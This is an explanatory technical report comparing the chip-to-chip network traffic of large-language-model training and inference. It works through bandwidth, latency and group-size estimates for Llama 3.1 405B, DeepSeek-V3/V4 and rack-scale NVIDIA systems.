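# Whether AI inference is coming to need the same chip-to-chip networks as training

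## How AI chips are connected and what convergence would mean

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model processes trillions of words of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Inference, or serving, means using the finished model to answer requests. Both run on AI accelerators ("chips" for short), which are processors that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

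Training and serving a large model both usually take more than one chip, but for different reasons. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum number of chips needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. On NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 GB of memory, serving the model takes 13 chips just to hold the weights. Training takes at least 102, because the chips must also hold the gradients (the corrections to each weight) and the optimiser's running records. But the size of a training cluster depends far more on how quickly the run must finish than on memory. One H100 would need about 3,000 years, and finishing in 60 days takes about 18,500 of them, close to the 16,000 or more that Meta reported using.

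Training has long depended on large, fast networks, while operators could often serve a finished model from one machine with eight chips. That contrast has weakened since NVIDIA began selling racks that link 72 chips as tightly as a server links eight, and since many of the largest models adopted designs that run well on such racks. Whether inference is coming to need the same chip-to-chip networks as training also matters for policy, because some export rules and verification proposals try to block large training runs, but not inference, by limiting the links between chips.

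### The tiers of connection

The shortest links run inside a server (or node), a single machine that typically holds four or eight chips. NVIDIA's version is NVLink, a proprietary connection much faster than ordinary networking. A scale-up domain is the set of chips that can reach one another over links of this fastest class. Until recently, each domain was usually a single server. *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard cluster as one whose fast links connect only the four or eight chips within each server. The scale-out network connects chips beyond the domain, using Ethernet or InfiniBand (a networking standard common in supercomputers). It can reach many thousands of chips but gives each far less bandwidth.

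Rack-scale systems extended the scale-up domain to a whole rack. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 has 18 trays of four chips each and nine trays of switches, which let any of the 72 chips reach any other over NVLink. Direct wiring would be impractical at this size, because connecting every pair of chips takes 2,556 links for 72 chips, compared with 28 for eight. Google's pods are scale-up domains larger than a rack, with up to 9,216 chips in the current generation.

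SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a May 2026 benchmark from a chip research firm, shows how sharply bandwidth drops when data leaves a server or rack. Each chip in a GB200 rack can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the other chips in the rack. Chips in a B200 server, which belong to the same generation, have the same 900 GB/s among the eight of them. Data going to another server passes through a network card rated at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, an eighteenth as much. Each chip in the GB200 rack has the same 400-gigabit card for outside traffic, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, so the drop is just as large, but the faster connections link 72 chips instead of eight.

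Vendors usually add the bandwidth of a link's two directions, which doubles the number. NVIDIA lists 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth for a GB200 board with two chips. That is 1.8 TB/s per chip, or 900 GB/s each way. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per chip. The NVLink figure agrees with vLLM (2026), an open-source serving software project, which puts the gain over GB200 at 1.7 times. All figures in the table are one-way.

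| System | Chips in the scale-up domain | Bandwidth per chip inside the domain | Bandwidth per chip to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | 225 GB/s |

From the GB200 rack to the Vera Rubin rack, each chip's bandwidth grew about 4.5 times on the outside network and 1.7 times on NVLink. Bandwidth now drops a little under sevenfold at the edge of the rack. That is still a large drop, but the speeds that count as "fast links" and "slow network" change with each generation. A Vera Rubin chip can send a quarter as much over its slow network as a GB200 chip can over its fast links.

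### How one model runs on many chips

A replica is one complete running copy of a model, spread over as many chips as it needs. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole input in parallel, at a speed limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. In decode, it produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chips spend most of each step fetching data from memory. They fetch the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. To summarize a 1,000-token article in 200 tokens, a replica processes the article's 1,000 tokens together in prefill, then takes about 200 decode steps. By the last step, the chips are reading cached results for nearly 1,200 tokens.

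The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations in progress, so it competes with the weights for memory. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.1 8B takes up 15 GiB of memory, and that one desktop machine then had room for the caches of 72 simultaneous sequences of 8,704 tokens. Two machines sharing a single copy of the model had room for 163, more than double, because the second machine added memory without needing its own set of weights.

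Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, so operators often run them on separate chips and send the KV cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips. One setup in the SemiAnalysis benchmark used four chips for prefill and 32 for decode.

Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, including Kimi K3, a recent open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. An MoE model has layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token. All the experts must be held in memory, but only the chosen ones are used in the arithmetic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion parameters per token. An MoE model can therefore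 need many chips for its memory while needing no more arithmetic per token than a much smaller dense model. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason why trillion-parameter models may need to be spread across many chips.

Engineers divide the work among chips in four main ways, and each produces its own kind of traffic.

Data parallelism runs several replicas of a model and divides the data among them. In ordinary serving, the replicas don't need to communicate. If two of them receive sixty requests, each can answer thirty. In training, each of the two would process half of a batch, and they would then have to combine their gradients before the next step to avoid becoming two different models. This exchange is called gradient synchronisation.

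Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so an even split across two groups of chips puts 63 on each. The first group sends its results to the second once per forward pass.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several chips. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, which eight chips can divide into 2,048 each. The next operation needs partial results from all eight, so the chips must stop and combine them in every layer, for every token. Other ways of splitting a model make the chips wait for one another less regularly.

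Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with four experts on two chips and two experts per token. Suppose chip A holds experts 1 and 2, chip B holds experts 3 and 4, and the router assigns one of chip A's tokens to experts 2 and 4. Chip A runs expert 2 itself, sends the token to chip B for expert 4, and merges the result it gets back with its own. With dozens of chips and thousands of tokens, every chip sends different data to every other chip. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all, and each MoE layer needs one to send the tokens out and another to return the results.

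Real deployments mix these methods. Meta served Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, with tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server and a two-stage pipeline between the two servers. This layout keeps the constant exchange of tensor parallelism on the fast links within each server and sends only the pipeline's occasional hand-offs over the network.

### Four measures of convergence

The claim that inference "needs the same network as training" runs together four quantities that can move separately.

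Group size is the number of chips that must share fast links, which can differ from the size of a replica. Xu and colleagues assume that a whole replica should sit in one domain, so they take 16 as the required domain size for Meta's 16-chip serving replica. But Meta ran that replica on two eight-chip servers, which suggests that eight was enough for the part that could not tolerate a slower link. Fast links across a wide group may also be cheaper or quicker without being strictly necessary. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with each layer's experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and so sent expert traffic over the cluster network.

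Bandwidth per chip is the amount of data that each chip must be able to send per second. Latency, as a measure of convergence, is how soon a whole exchange must finish. Xu and colleagues relate the two with a standard approximation:

T ≈ rα + D/B

T is the time the exchange takes, r the number of rounds that must happen one after another, α the fixed delay in each round, D the data each chip sends, and B the bandwidth. Suppose an exchange has one round with a fixed delay of 5 microseconds. If each chip sends 9 megabytes, the exchange takes 15 microseconds at 900 GB/s and 185 microseconds at 50 GB/s. If each chip sends 9 kilobytes, the exchange takes about 5 microseconds at either bandwidth, and only a shorter fixed delay would speed it up noticeably.

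Training and the prefill of long inputs depend mainly on bandwidth because they move large blocks of data. Decode moves small blocks many times per token, so it is more sensitive to the fixed delay in each transfer. Xu and colleagues estimate that the large transfers need roughly 100–500 GB/s per chip, and that those in decode need latencies of a few to tens of microseconds. A network built for serving could in principle need lower latency but less bandwidth than a training network.

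The remaining measure is how much data has to pass between tightly linked groups of chips. A diagram by Xu and colleagues isolates this measure. It shows 16 chips holding two replicas of a model, eight chips each, with the same mixture of pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism in both replicas. For serving, each replica has its own domain, and the two could be in different buildings because neither waits for the other to produce a token. For training, the replicas have to synchronise gradients, so the diagram places all 16 chips in one domain to keep that exchange on the fast links, though it could also cross the scale-out network at a lower speed. The replicas have the same size and internal layout in both cases, but only training requires them to exchange data. A control that capped groups at four chips would hinder both workloads, while one that throttled traffic between groups of eight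 would hinder only training.

Llama 3.1 405B shows the same pattern at full scale. Meta used eight-way tensor parallelism for both training and serving, so the most tightly coupled group was the same size in both. A training replica had 16 pipeline stages and therefore 128 chips, while a serving replica had two stages and 16 chips. Xu and colleagues estimate that a 60-day training run needs about 145 replicas, all combining gradients. Serving might use as many replicas if demand were high enough, but they would have no gradients to combine.

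Separate groups in a serving system exchange some data, most obviously the KV cache when prefill and decode run on different chips. That transfer happens when a request moves from prefill to decode, not with every token.

### Two views of where serving stands

On one view, inference now needs the same kind of network as training because models are served across whole racks. Wei and colleagues write that production MoE models with hundreds of billions of parameters now require expert parallelism across 32 or 64 chips for both training and serving. Their software relies on fast rack-wide links to balance the load among experts, and it came within about 6 percent of the ideal throughput in both training and prefill. SemiAnalysis measured the benefit of rack-scale serving in decode. At 125 tokens per second for each user, a GB200 rack serving DeepSeek R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters,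 produced 4.39 times as many tokens per chip as B200 servers did.

Training has been moving towards the same equipment. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a study of MoE training on 72-chip racks, describes a rapid shift from small groups of chips on a commodity network to domains of tens to thousands of chips. NVIDIA sells the Vera Rubin rack for everything from pretraining to real-time inference. This evidence concerns group size and bandwidth, though. Using identical racks for training and serving does not show how much data the racks need to send one another.

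The opposing view is that most serving still needs one server or less. Many useful models are small, and the desktop benchmark covers models of up to 235 billion parameters on one or two desktop machines. Memory per chip has also been growing. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which need 13 H100s, fit on six of NVIDIA's B200s or four of AMD's MI355X by the same calculation, not counting the KV cache. NVIDIA also offers its Rubin chip in an eight-chip server, which it advertises for agentic AI and reasoning models as well as for training.

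Some of the evidence supports both views. RTInsights' *MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports that in the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, 10 percent of the submitted systems had more than ten nodes, up from 2 percent six months earlier, and the largest had 288 chips. The increase favours the first view, but 90 percent of the systems still had ten nodes or fewer, which favours the second. That support is limited, since ten nodes is well above one, and companies enter these rounds to show off their hardware, so the entries are a poor guide to what people run. The SemiAnalysis results are also mixed. The rack's 4.39-fold lead shrinks to 1.15-fold at 25 tokens per second per user, and at 250 the B200 servers are slightly ahead. However, those B200 systems spanned several servers, with expert parallelism confined to groups of eight chips, so they are evidence that an eight-chip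 scale-up domain can be enough at some speeds, but not that a single server can be.

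## What training and serving each send between chips

The approximation T ≈ rα + D/B gives the time of any exchange between chips, in training or in serving, once we know D, the number of bytes each chip has to send. Xu and colleagues estimate D for each way of dividing a model. In the table, N is the number of tokens in the exchange, H is the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token), and b is the number of bytes per number. Each token uses k experts, and f is the fraction of those experts on other chips. P is the number of parameters whose gradients a chip combines with those of other replicas, and g is the number of bytes per gradient.

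| Method | What a chip sends | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, within every layer | N × H × b each time |
| Pipeline parallelism | The output of one stage, to the next stage | N × H × b |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens to their experts, then results back, in every MoE layer | f × N × k × H × b in each direction |
| Data parallelism (training only) | Gradients, once per step | P × g |

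The first three payloads grow with the number of tokens, and their formulas are the same for training and serving. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips repeat these exchanges in the opposite direction, sending gradients instead of results. The fourth payload occurs only in training and grows with the number of parameters.

Chips can send more data than the payload itself. A ring all-reduce, a common way to add up partial results, passes pieces of data around a circle of chips. With n chips, each sends 2(n−1)/n times the payload, or 1.75 times for a group of eight.

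At Llama 3.1 405B's width of 16,384 and two bytes per number, 8,192 tokens make a payload of 268 MB. Each chip in an eight-way tensor-parallel group then sends 470 MB. Sending that in 1 to 2 milliseconds requires 235 to 470 GB/s. Passing the same tokens to the next pipeline stage in that time requires 134 to 268 GB/s and happens once per stage instead of several times per layer. Xu and colleagues chose these time limits as illustrations, and shorter limits would require proportionally more bandwidth. The calculation applies both to an 8,192-token prompt in prefill and to the forward pass of an 8,192-token training sequence, the length Meta used for most of Llama's training.

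### Training Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) are no longer current, but Meta and DeepSeek published enough about both models to reconstruct the traffic between chips.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training Llama's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed can do about 2 × 10²¹ operations in 60 days, so finishing in that time would need a cluster of about 18,500 chips, or 145 replicas of 128 chips each.

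*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta configuration of 16,384 chips in 128 replicas. In each step, every replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens across all replicas. Each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, so a step took about six seconds. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much data each chip sent per step.

Tensor parallelism accounted for most of the traffic between chips. A typical pipeline stage held eight of the model's 126 layers. If the chips combine partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, as is usual, each chip sends about 240 GB per step. NVLink on an H100 carries 450 GB/s each way and could move that in about half a second. A 50 GB/s network card would need almost five seconds of a six-second step. Pipeline hand-offs were far smaller, at about 4.3 GB in each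 direction for one stage boundary. However, Meta gave each chip several separate slices of the model, which multiplies the number of boundaries.

Each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters, and Meta combined their gradients at four bytes per parameter, which makes 12.7 GB. The chips then shared the updated weights at two bytes per parameter, adding 6.3 GB. The total is about 19 GB per chip per step, roughly a thirteenth of the tensor-parallel traffic and an average of only 3 GB/s over the step.

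Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server and put pipeline parallelism on the network. Data parallelism got the longest routes, because the chips can fetch weights and combine gradients while they compute. The network connected chips at full speed within blocks of 3,072. Between blocks, it had a seventh of the capacity the chips could use if they all sent data at once, or about 7 GB/s per chip. That is still more than the 3 GB/s average, although gradient traffic arrives in bursts.

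A training network can therefore be fairly slow between replicas, but it has to reach all of them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training cluster of B200 servers that keeps tensor parallelism inside each server and combines gradients across all the servers over InfiniBand. In that cluster, one slow server stalls the whole job. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, and a single chip failure could force the entire job to restart. If one of several independent serving replicas fails, the others keep running.

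Long inputs can enlarge a training replica further. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta also split each sequence into parts across 16 sets of chips, a method called context parallelism. Each replica then took 2,048 chips, and the cluster held only eight replicas. Tokens in one part refer back to tokens in another, so the chips within a replica had to exchange attention data (the keys and values that a KV cache stores in serving).

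### Training DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with NVLink bandwidth reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, to comply with regulations. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient on the slower links (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layout of 16 pipeline stages with 64 chips each. One full set of experts therefore took 1,024 chips, and the cluster held two sets. Each layer's 256 experts were spread across 64 chips, four to a chip, which put the heaviest exchange on the network between servers, the opposite of Meta's arrangement.

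DeepSeek adapted the model to the network by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, and the token would have to be sent across the network up to eight times. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then forwards it to the right chips within that server. The outgoing copy uses one byte per number, and the returning result uses two.

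For each token, the forward pass sends 7,168 numbers to as many as four servers and back in each of 58 MoE layers. Each number takes three bytes for the round trip, so the total is up to 5 MB. The backward pass sends about the same again. Zhao and colleagues report a step time of 19.9 seconds and 273 billion tokens per day, which implies about 63 million tokens per step. At 10 MB per token, each of the 2,048 chips sends up to 306 GB per step, or 15 GB/s on average. In practice, a chip can get about 40 GB/s from its network card, so the exchange would take nearly eight seconds if it ran alone.

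DeepSeek put the ratio of computation to communication at about one to one. The chips would have been idle for much of the run if they had alternated between the two. A scheduling method called DualPipe overlaps one batch's communication with another's computation, so the transfers add little time.

Gradients were a small part of DeepSeek-V3's traffic. The experts contain about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and only two copies of each expert had to be kept in sync. Each of the other 17 billion parameters had a copy on every chip in its pipeline stage. With four-byte gradients and two-byte weights, each chip sent roughly 8 GB per step, not counting the second set of parameters that DualPipe keeps. That averages 0.4 GB/s, less than a seventh of Llama's rate.

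### How current models compare

Models have grown since then, but the messages between chips haven't grown in proportion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, but the same width (7,168) and number of layers (61). The growth is in the experts, which are larger, with 384 in each layer instead of 256. Each token uses six experts instead of eight, so V4-Pro would send a quarter less per token than V3 if every expert received a separate copy. However, DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit, so a token can now go to as many as six servers.

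Gradient data has grown more slowly than the parameter count because DeepSeek now sends expert gradients at two bytes each instead of four. The table shows the size of one full set of gradients. The V4-Pro figure is calculated at two bytes for every parameter, since nearly all of them belong to experts.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | One set of gradients | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
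| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1.6 TB | 16.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 2.7 TB | 63 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 94 million |

With equal numbers of replicas, V4-Pro would exchange about a third as many gradient bytes per token as Llama. But each token needs only about an eighth of the arithmetic, so the chips finish it sooner. Per operation, V4-Pro exchanges nearly three times as many gradient bytes as Llama, though about 40 percent fewer than V3. MoE models do less arithmetic per token but still have to synchronise all their experts, and larger batches offset only part of the difference.

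The groups of chips that share experts in training haven't all become wider either. DeepSeek used groups of 64 chips for V3, and other developers have trained large MoE models with much smaller ones. *Dion3* (2026), a study of training algorithms, gives the layout of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, as groups of 256 chips, each divided into 16 pipeline stages with 16-way expert parallelism. Arcee kept expert parallelism within a single server when it trained Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

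### Serving a mixture-of-experts model

Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to estimate the bandwidth that expert parallelism requires. Suppose one chip holds 512 tokens and each must go to eight experts, all on other chips. The payload is

512 tokens × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 58.7 MB.

The experts return about the same amount, for a total of 117.4 MB. If both transfers together must finish within 0.5 to 1 millisecond, the chip needs 117 to 235 GB/s. A 50 GB/s network card is much too slow for that, while the NVLink connections in a GB200 rack provide about four times the higher figure.

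Some of these assumptions overstate the requirement. DeepSeek sends tokens out at one byte per number, which reduces the total to 88 MB. Forwarding tokens inside servers saves more. If the experts occupy four servers and each token crosses once to each of the other three, the network between servers carries only 22 MB in each direction at two bytes per number.

But the time limit may be too generous. Over 58 MoE layers, 0.5 to 1 millisecond per layer adds up to 29 to 58 milliseconds for one pass through the model. That is acceptable in prefill, where one pass can cover thousands of tokens. In decode, it would limit each user to between 17 and 34 tokens per second. Producing 100 tokens per second with the same 512 tokens on each chip would require about 680 GB/s, even if the chips did nothing but communicate.

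DeepSeek's prefill system shows how closely this traffic resembles training traffic. Its smallest unit was 32 H800s in four servers, with each layer's experts spread over all 32. It exchanged data the same way as in training, sending it first across the network between servers and then over NVLink. It also processed two small batches at once, so that it could compute one while communicating data for the other.

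The number of bytes is similar too. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, calculate that V3 sends 5 MB between servers for each token in a 32-chip prefill group, the same as the estimate above for the forward pass in training. The two figures match because differences in their assumptions happen to cancel. Liu and colleagues assume two bytes in both directions and three remote servers, while the training estimate assumes one byte out, two bytes back and up to four servers. A prompt of 131,072 tokens produces about 650 GB of traffic between the servers, which takes at least 0.4 seconds with a 50 GB/s card on every chip.

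How much bandwidth the exchange needs depends on whether the chips can compute while it runs. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding the communication time completely behind computation. If h is the width of the model and d is the inner width of each expert, running one token through one expert takes 6hd operations, and sending it there and back takes 3h bytes. The model therefore does 2d operations for every byte it sends. For V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough to keep the exchange hidden on chips doing about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

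A B200 peaks at 2,250 trillion operations per second at two-byte precision, so it would need about 370 GB/s to hide V4-Pro's exchange at full speed. V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, which raises the requirement to about 550 GB/s. One-byte precision roughly doubles both the peak speed and the bandwidth needed. Real workloads run below the peak and need proportionally less bandwidth. The condition is the same for a forward pass in training and for prefill, since it depends on the shape of the experts and the speed of the chip.

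DeepSeek concludes that bandwidth beyond this point brings diminishing returns, and that its current software can tolerate slower links. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that MoE models and smaller KV caches shift the main constraint in serving from memory towards the links between chips and the balance of work among experts, and it calls high-bandwidth links such as NVLink indispensable. The two positions are largely compatible, because DeepSeek's threshold for a modern chip is hundreds of GB/s, several times what an ordinary network card provides. The threshold also assumes that a chip has enough computation to do during transfers to hide the time they take, which may not be true when it is decoding for only a few users.

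### The delay limit in decode

When Llama 3.1 405B decodes a single token, each exchange between chips carries only 32.8 KB, which a 900 GB/s link sends in less than a tenth of a microsecond. Nearly all of an exchange's time is fixed delay. Xu and colleagues assume that a user should receive a new token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and that communication may take a tenth of that, or 1 to 2.5 milliseconds. The chips combine partial results twice in each of the 126 layers, so they must complete 252 exchanges in succession, with only 4 to 10 microseconds for each.

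Zhao and colleagues measured the delay for a 64-byte message at 3.3 microseconds over NVLink, 2.8 to 3.7 over InfiniBand, and 3.6 to 5.6 over RoCE, a form of Ethernet for fast transfers between machines. A single round can take up most of the stricter limit. A ring all-reduce over eight chips has 14 rounds, which would take about 47 microseconds at NVLink's measured delay. Fast decoding needs methods with fewer rounds, such as having every chip send its partial results to all the others at once.

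The same 47-microsecond delay matters little in training. Sending 470 MB over an H100's NVLink takes about a millisecond, so the delay would add less than 5 percent. Meta's training network had delays of up to tens of microseconds on its longer routes, which was tolerable for gradients but would have exceeded the limit for tensor parallelism in decode. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one communication library to provide both high throughput for synchronous training and low latency for inference.

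Zhao and colleagues measured no clear advantage for NVLink over InfiniBand on tiny messages. NVLink's advantage is bandwidth, which decode also needs once many users share the chips. With 64 conversations in progress, each all-reduce in Llama carries a payload of 2.1 MB, and each chip sends 3.7 MB. The transfer alone takes 4 microseconds at 900 GB/s and 73 microseconds at 50 GB/s. A network with low delay but little bandwidth would be adequate only for small batches, which are expensive to serve.

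Expert parallelism leads to a similar result. Zhao and colleagues consider a chip that sends 32 tokens to nine experts each, eight selected by the router and one that every token uses. Sending the tokens to the experts and returning the results takes 121 microseconds in total at 50 GB/s and 6.7 at 900 GB/s. If two batches take turns communicating and computation adds no time, each user could in theory receive at most 67 tokens per second at the lower bandwidth and about 1,200 at the higher.

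Those ceilings leave out the fixed delay. Adding 3.3 microseconds to each of the two exchanges would double the communication time at 900 GB/s and cut the ceiling to about 600 tokens per second. At 50 GB/s, a similar delay would add only about 6 percent to the communication time, so decode depends more on latency as links get faster.

Some training has the same network needs as serving. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers is inference, so it creates the same traffic between chips as serving, although the chips still have to synchronise gradients when the model learns from the answers. *DeepSeek-V4* groups this generation with fast serving for AI agents as work that is especially sensitive to latency, and notes that it often involves small batches.

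### Passing a request from prefill to decode

The size of the KV cache that prefill chips send to decode chips depends on how the model stores earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the information for each token into 512 numbers per layer and adds 64 numbers that encode the token's position. The cache for one token is therefore

576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes,

or about 70 KB. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't use this compression and needs 516 KB. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, V3 has to transfer 2.3 GB and Llama 16.9 GB. A single 50 GB/s network card could send the first in 46 milliseconds and the second in about a third of a second.

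The transfer from prefill chips to decode chips is small compared with the traffic inside a replica. For every token of the prompt, V3's prefill chips send about 5 MB between servers to reach the experts, 71 times as much as they later send to the decode chips. The transfer can also tolerate far more delay than an exchange between experts, because no layer has to wait for a reply.

Cache traffic can still be heavy in a busy system. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calculates the required transfer rate by dividing the size of the cache by the time prefill takes. One running copy of MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 gigabits per second (7.5 GB/s) when prompts are 32,000 tokens long. A data centre's internal network can easily carry that, but it exceeds the capacity of a typical machine's Ethernet connection to other data centres.

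Newer models have smaller caches, which reduces the traffic of each hand-off. With a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. DeepSeek also keeps caches on disk, so that requests with the same opening text don't have to repeat the prefill. Meanwhile, operators are dividing the work further, which creates more hand-offs. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek runs image processing, prefill and decode as three services that it can scale independently.

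Serving can send data between chips at an average rate within the range estimated for training. If the copy of MiniMax-M2.5 runs on an eight-chip server, it sends a little under 1 GB/s per chip to the decode machines, compared with estimates for gradients of 0.4 GB/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 and 3 GB/s for Llama. But a prefill group sends each cache to only one decode group, while a training replica has to synchronise with all the others.

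### Training and serving on the four measures

The table uses the layouts and estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, with Kimi K2 Thinking as a newer example.

| Measure | Training | Serving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 8 chips for tensor parallelism in Llama; 64 for experts in V3, 16 in Kimi K2 | 8 chips for tensor parallelism in Llama; 32 for experts in V3's prefill | Similar |
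| Bandwidth per chip inside a replica | 235–470 GB/s for Llama's tensor parallelism | The same for Llama's prefill; 117–235 GB/s for V3's experts | Similar; decode needs less for small batches |
| Latency | Large exchanges take about a millisecond, so microseconds matter little | 4–10 microseconds per exchange when Llama decodes | Stricter in serving |
| Traffic between groups | All replicas synchronise in every step; each chip sends about 19 GB per 6 seconds for Llama, 8 GB per 20 seconds for V3 | Replicas don't synchronise; prefill sends decode about 70 KB per prompt token for V3 | Different in kind |

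## When a wider and faster network pays for itself in serving

An operator can spread the experts of an MoE model over four chips or over hundreds. With a wider group, each chip has fewer expert weights to read from memory, but more of the traffic between chips has to leave the server and eventually the rack. A wide, fast network pays for itself if the time it saves is worth more than the extra hardware costs, which depends largely on how quickly each user needs the answer.

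### What wide groups save

During decode, a chip reads the weights of every expert it holds that receives at least one token. DeepSeek R1, which has the same structure as V3, has about 654 billion parameters in its experts. At half a byte per parameter, a precision that current NVIDIA chips support, the experts take up 327 GB. If eight B200s share them, each chip holds 41 GB and takes 5.1 milliseconds to read it all at 8 TB/s. With 32 chips, each holds about 10 GB and takes 1.3 milliseconds. A user who gets 125 tokens per second receives one every 8 milliseconds, so saving nearly 4 milliseconds per step makes a large difference. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* gives a similar example for a model with 384 experts per layer, where each chip holds 96 of them in a group of four chips and 24 in a group of 16.

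Wide groups also make it easier to give each expert enough work. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* calculates how much is enough. A B200 can do about 281 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With two-byte weights, an expert therefore needs about 281 tokens per step before arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory. R1 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so the whole group needs

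281 × 256 / 8 ≈ 9,000 tokens per step.

Lower precision leaves this number unchanged, because arithmetic speeds up as the weights shrink. The number of chips doesn't affect it either, but it does determine how many conversations each chip handles. Eight chips would have to handle 1,125 each, while 32 chips would handle 281 each. At 2,048 tokens per conversation, the KV caches would take up 162 GB on each of the eight chips. The expert weights would add 41 GB, for a total of 203 GB, which is more than the 192 GB on a B200. Each of the 32 chips would need only about 50 GB for caches and weights together.

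Both savings require many simultaneous users. A single conversation uses only eight experts per layer, so most of the weights go unread no matter how many chips the operator spreads them across. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* adds that smaller models with fewer experts gain less, because the extra communication can outweigh the savings.

### Slower exchanges and uneven loads

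The amount of data sent between chips per token grows only slightly as a group widens. In a group of eight, 7/8 of a token's experts are on other chips, and in a group of 32, 31/32 are. The route the data takes matters more than the amount. If the 32 chips sit in eight-chip servers, three-quarters of the experts are in other servers, reached over a much slower link.

With 128 conversations per chip, *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts one exchange at 17.65 microseconds over NVLink and 151.8 microseconds over a 100 GB/s InfiniBand network. R1 needs two exchanges in each of 58 layers, which adds up to 2 milliseconds per step over NVLink and 17.6 milliseconds over InfiniBand. If each step produces one token, InfiniBand limits a user to 57 tokens per second, even if computation takes no time. Liu and colleagues cite the AI company Perplexity, which measured these exchanges at 60 percent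 of each layer's time when DeepSeek-V3 ran on 128 H100s. Overlapping them with computation reduced the share to 32 percent.

Uneven loads also slow wide groups more. Some experts are used more than others, and all the chips have to wait for the busiest chip. In a wider group, each chip holds fewer experts, so heavily and lightly used experts are less likely to balance out on the same chip. In simulations in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, strongly skewed routing made the load imbalance 6.13 times as high in a 256-chip group with one expert per chip as in 32-chip groups with eight per chip.

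The usual remedy is to put copies of popular experts on several chips. NVIDIA's balancer can choose the placement in advance from past traffic, or move experts while the model is running, loading the new weights between passes. But Wei and colleagues found that past traffic doesn't reliably predict which experts will be popular, since these changed from one batch to the next and differed between science and coding questions. Balancing on outdated counts sometimes made the imbalance worse.

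The UltraEP system waits until the router has assigned the tokens. Every chip then calculates the same plan, copies overloaded experts into spare memory on other chips, and redirects some of the tokens to the copies. Without balancing, the busiest chip had between 1.30 and 4.01 times the average load. UltraEP reduced this to 1.01–1.04 times and raised average throughput across training and prefill by a factor of 1.49.

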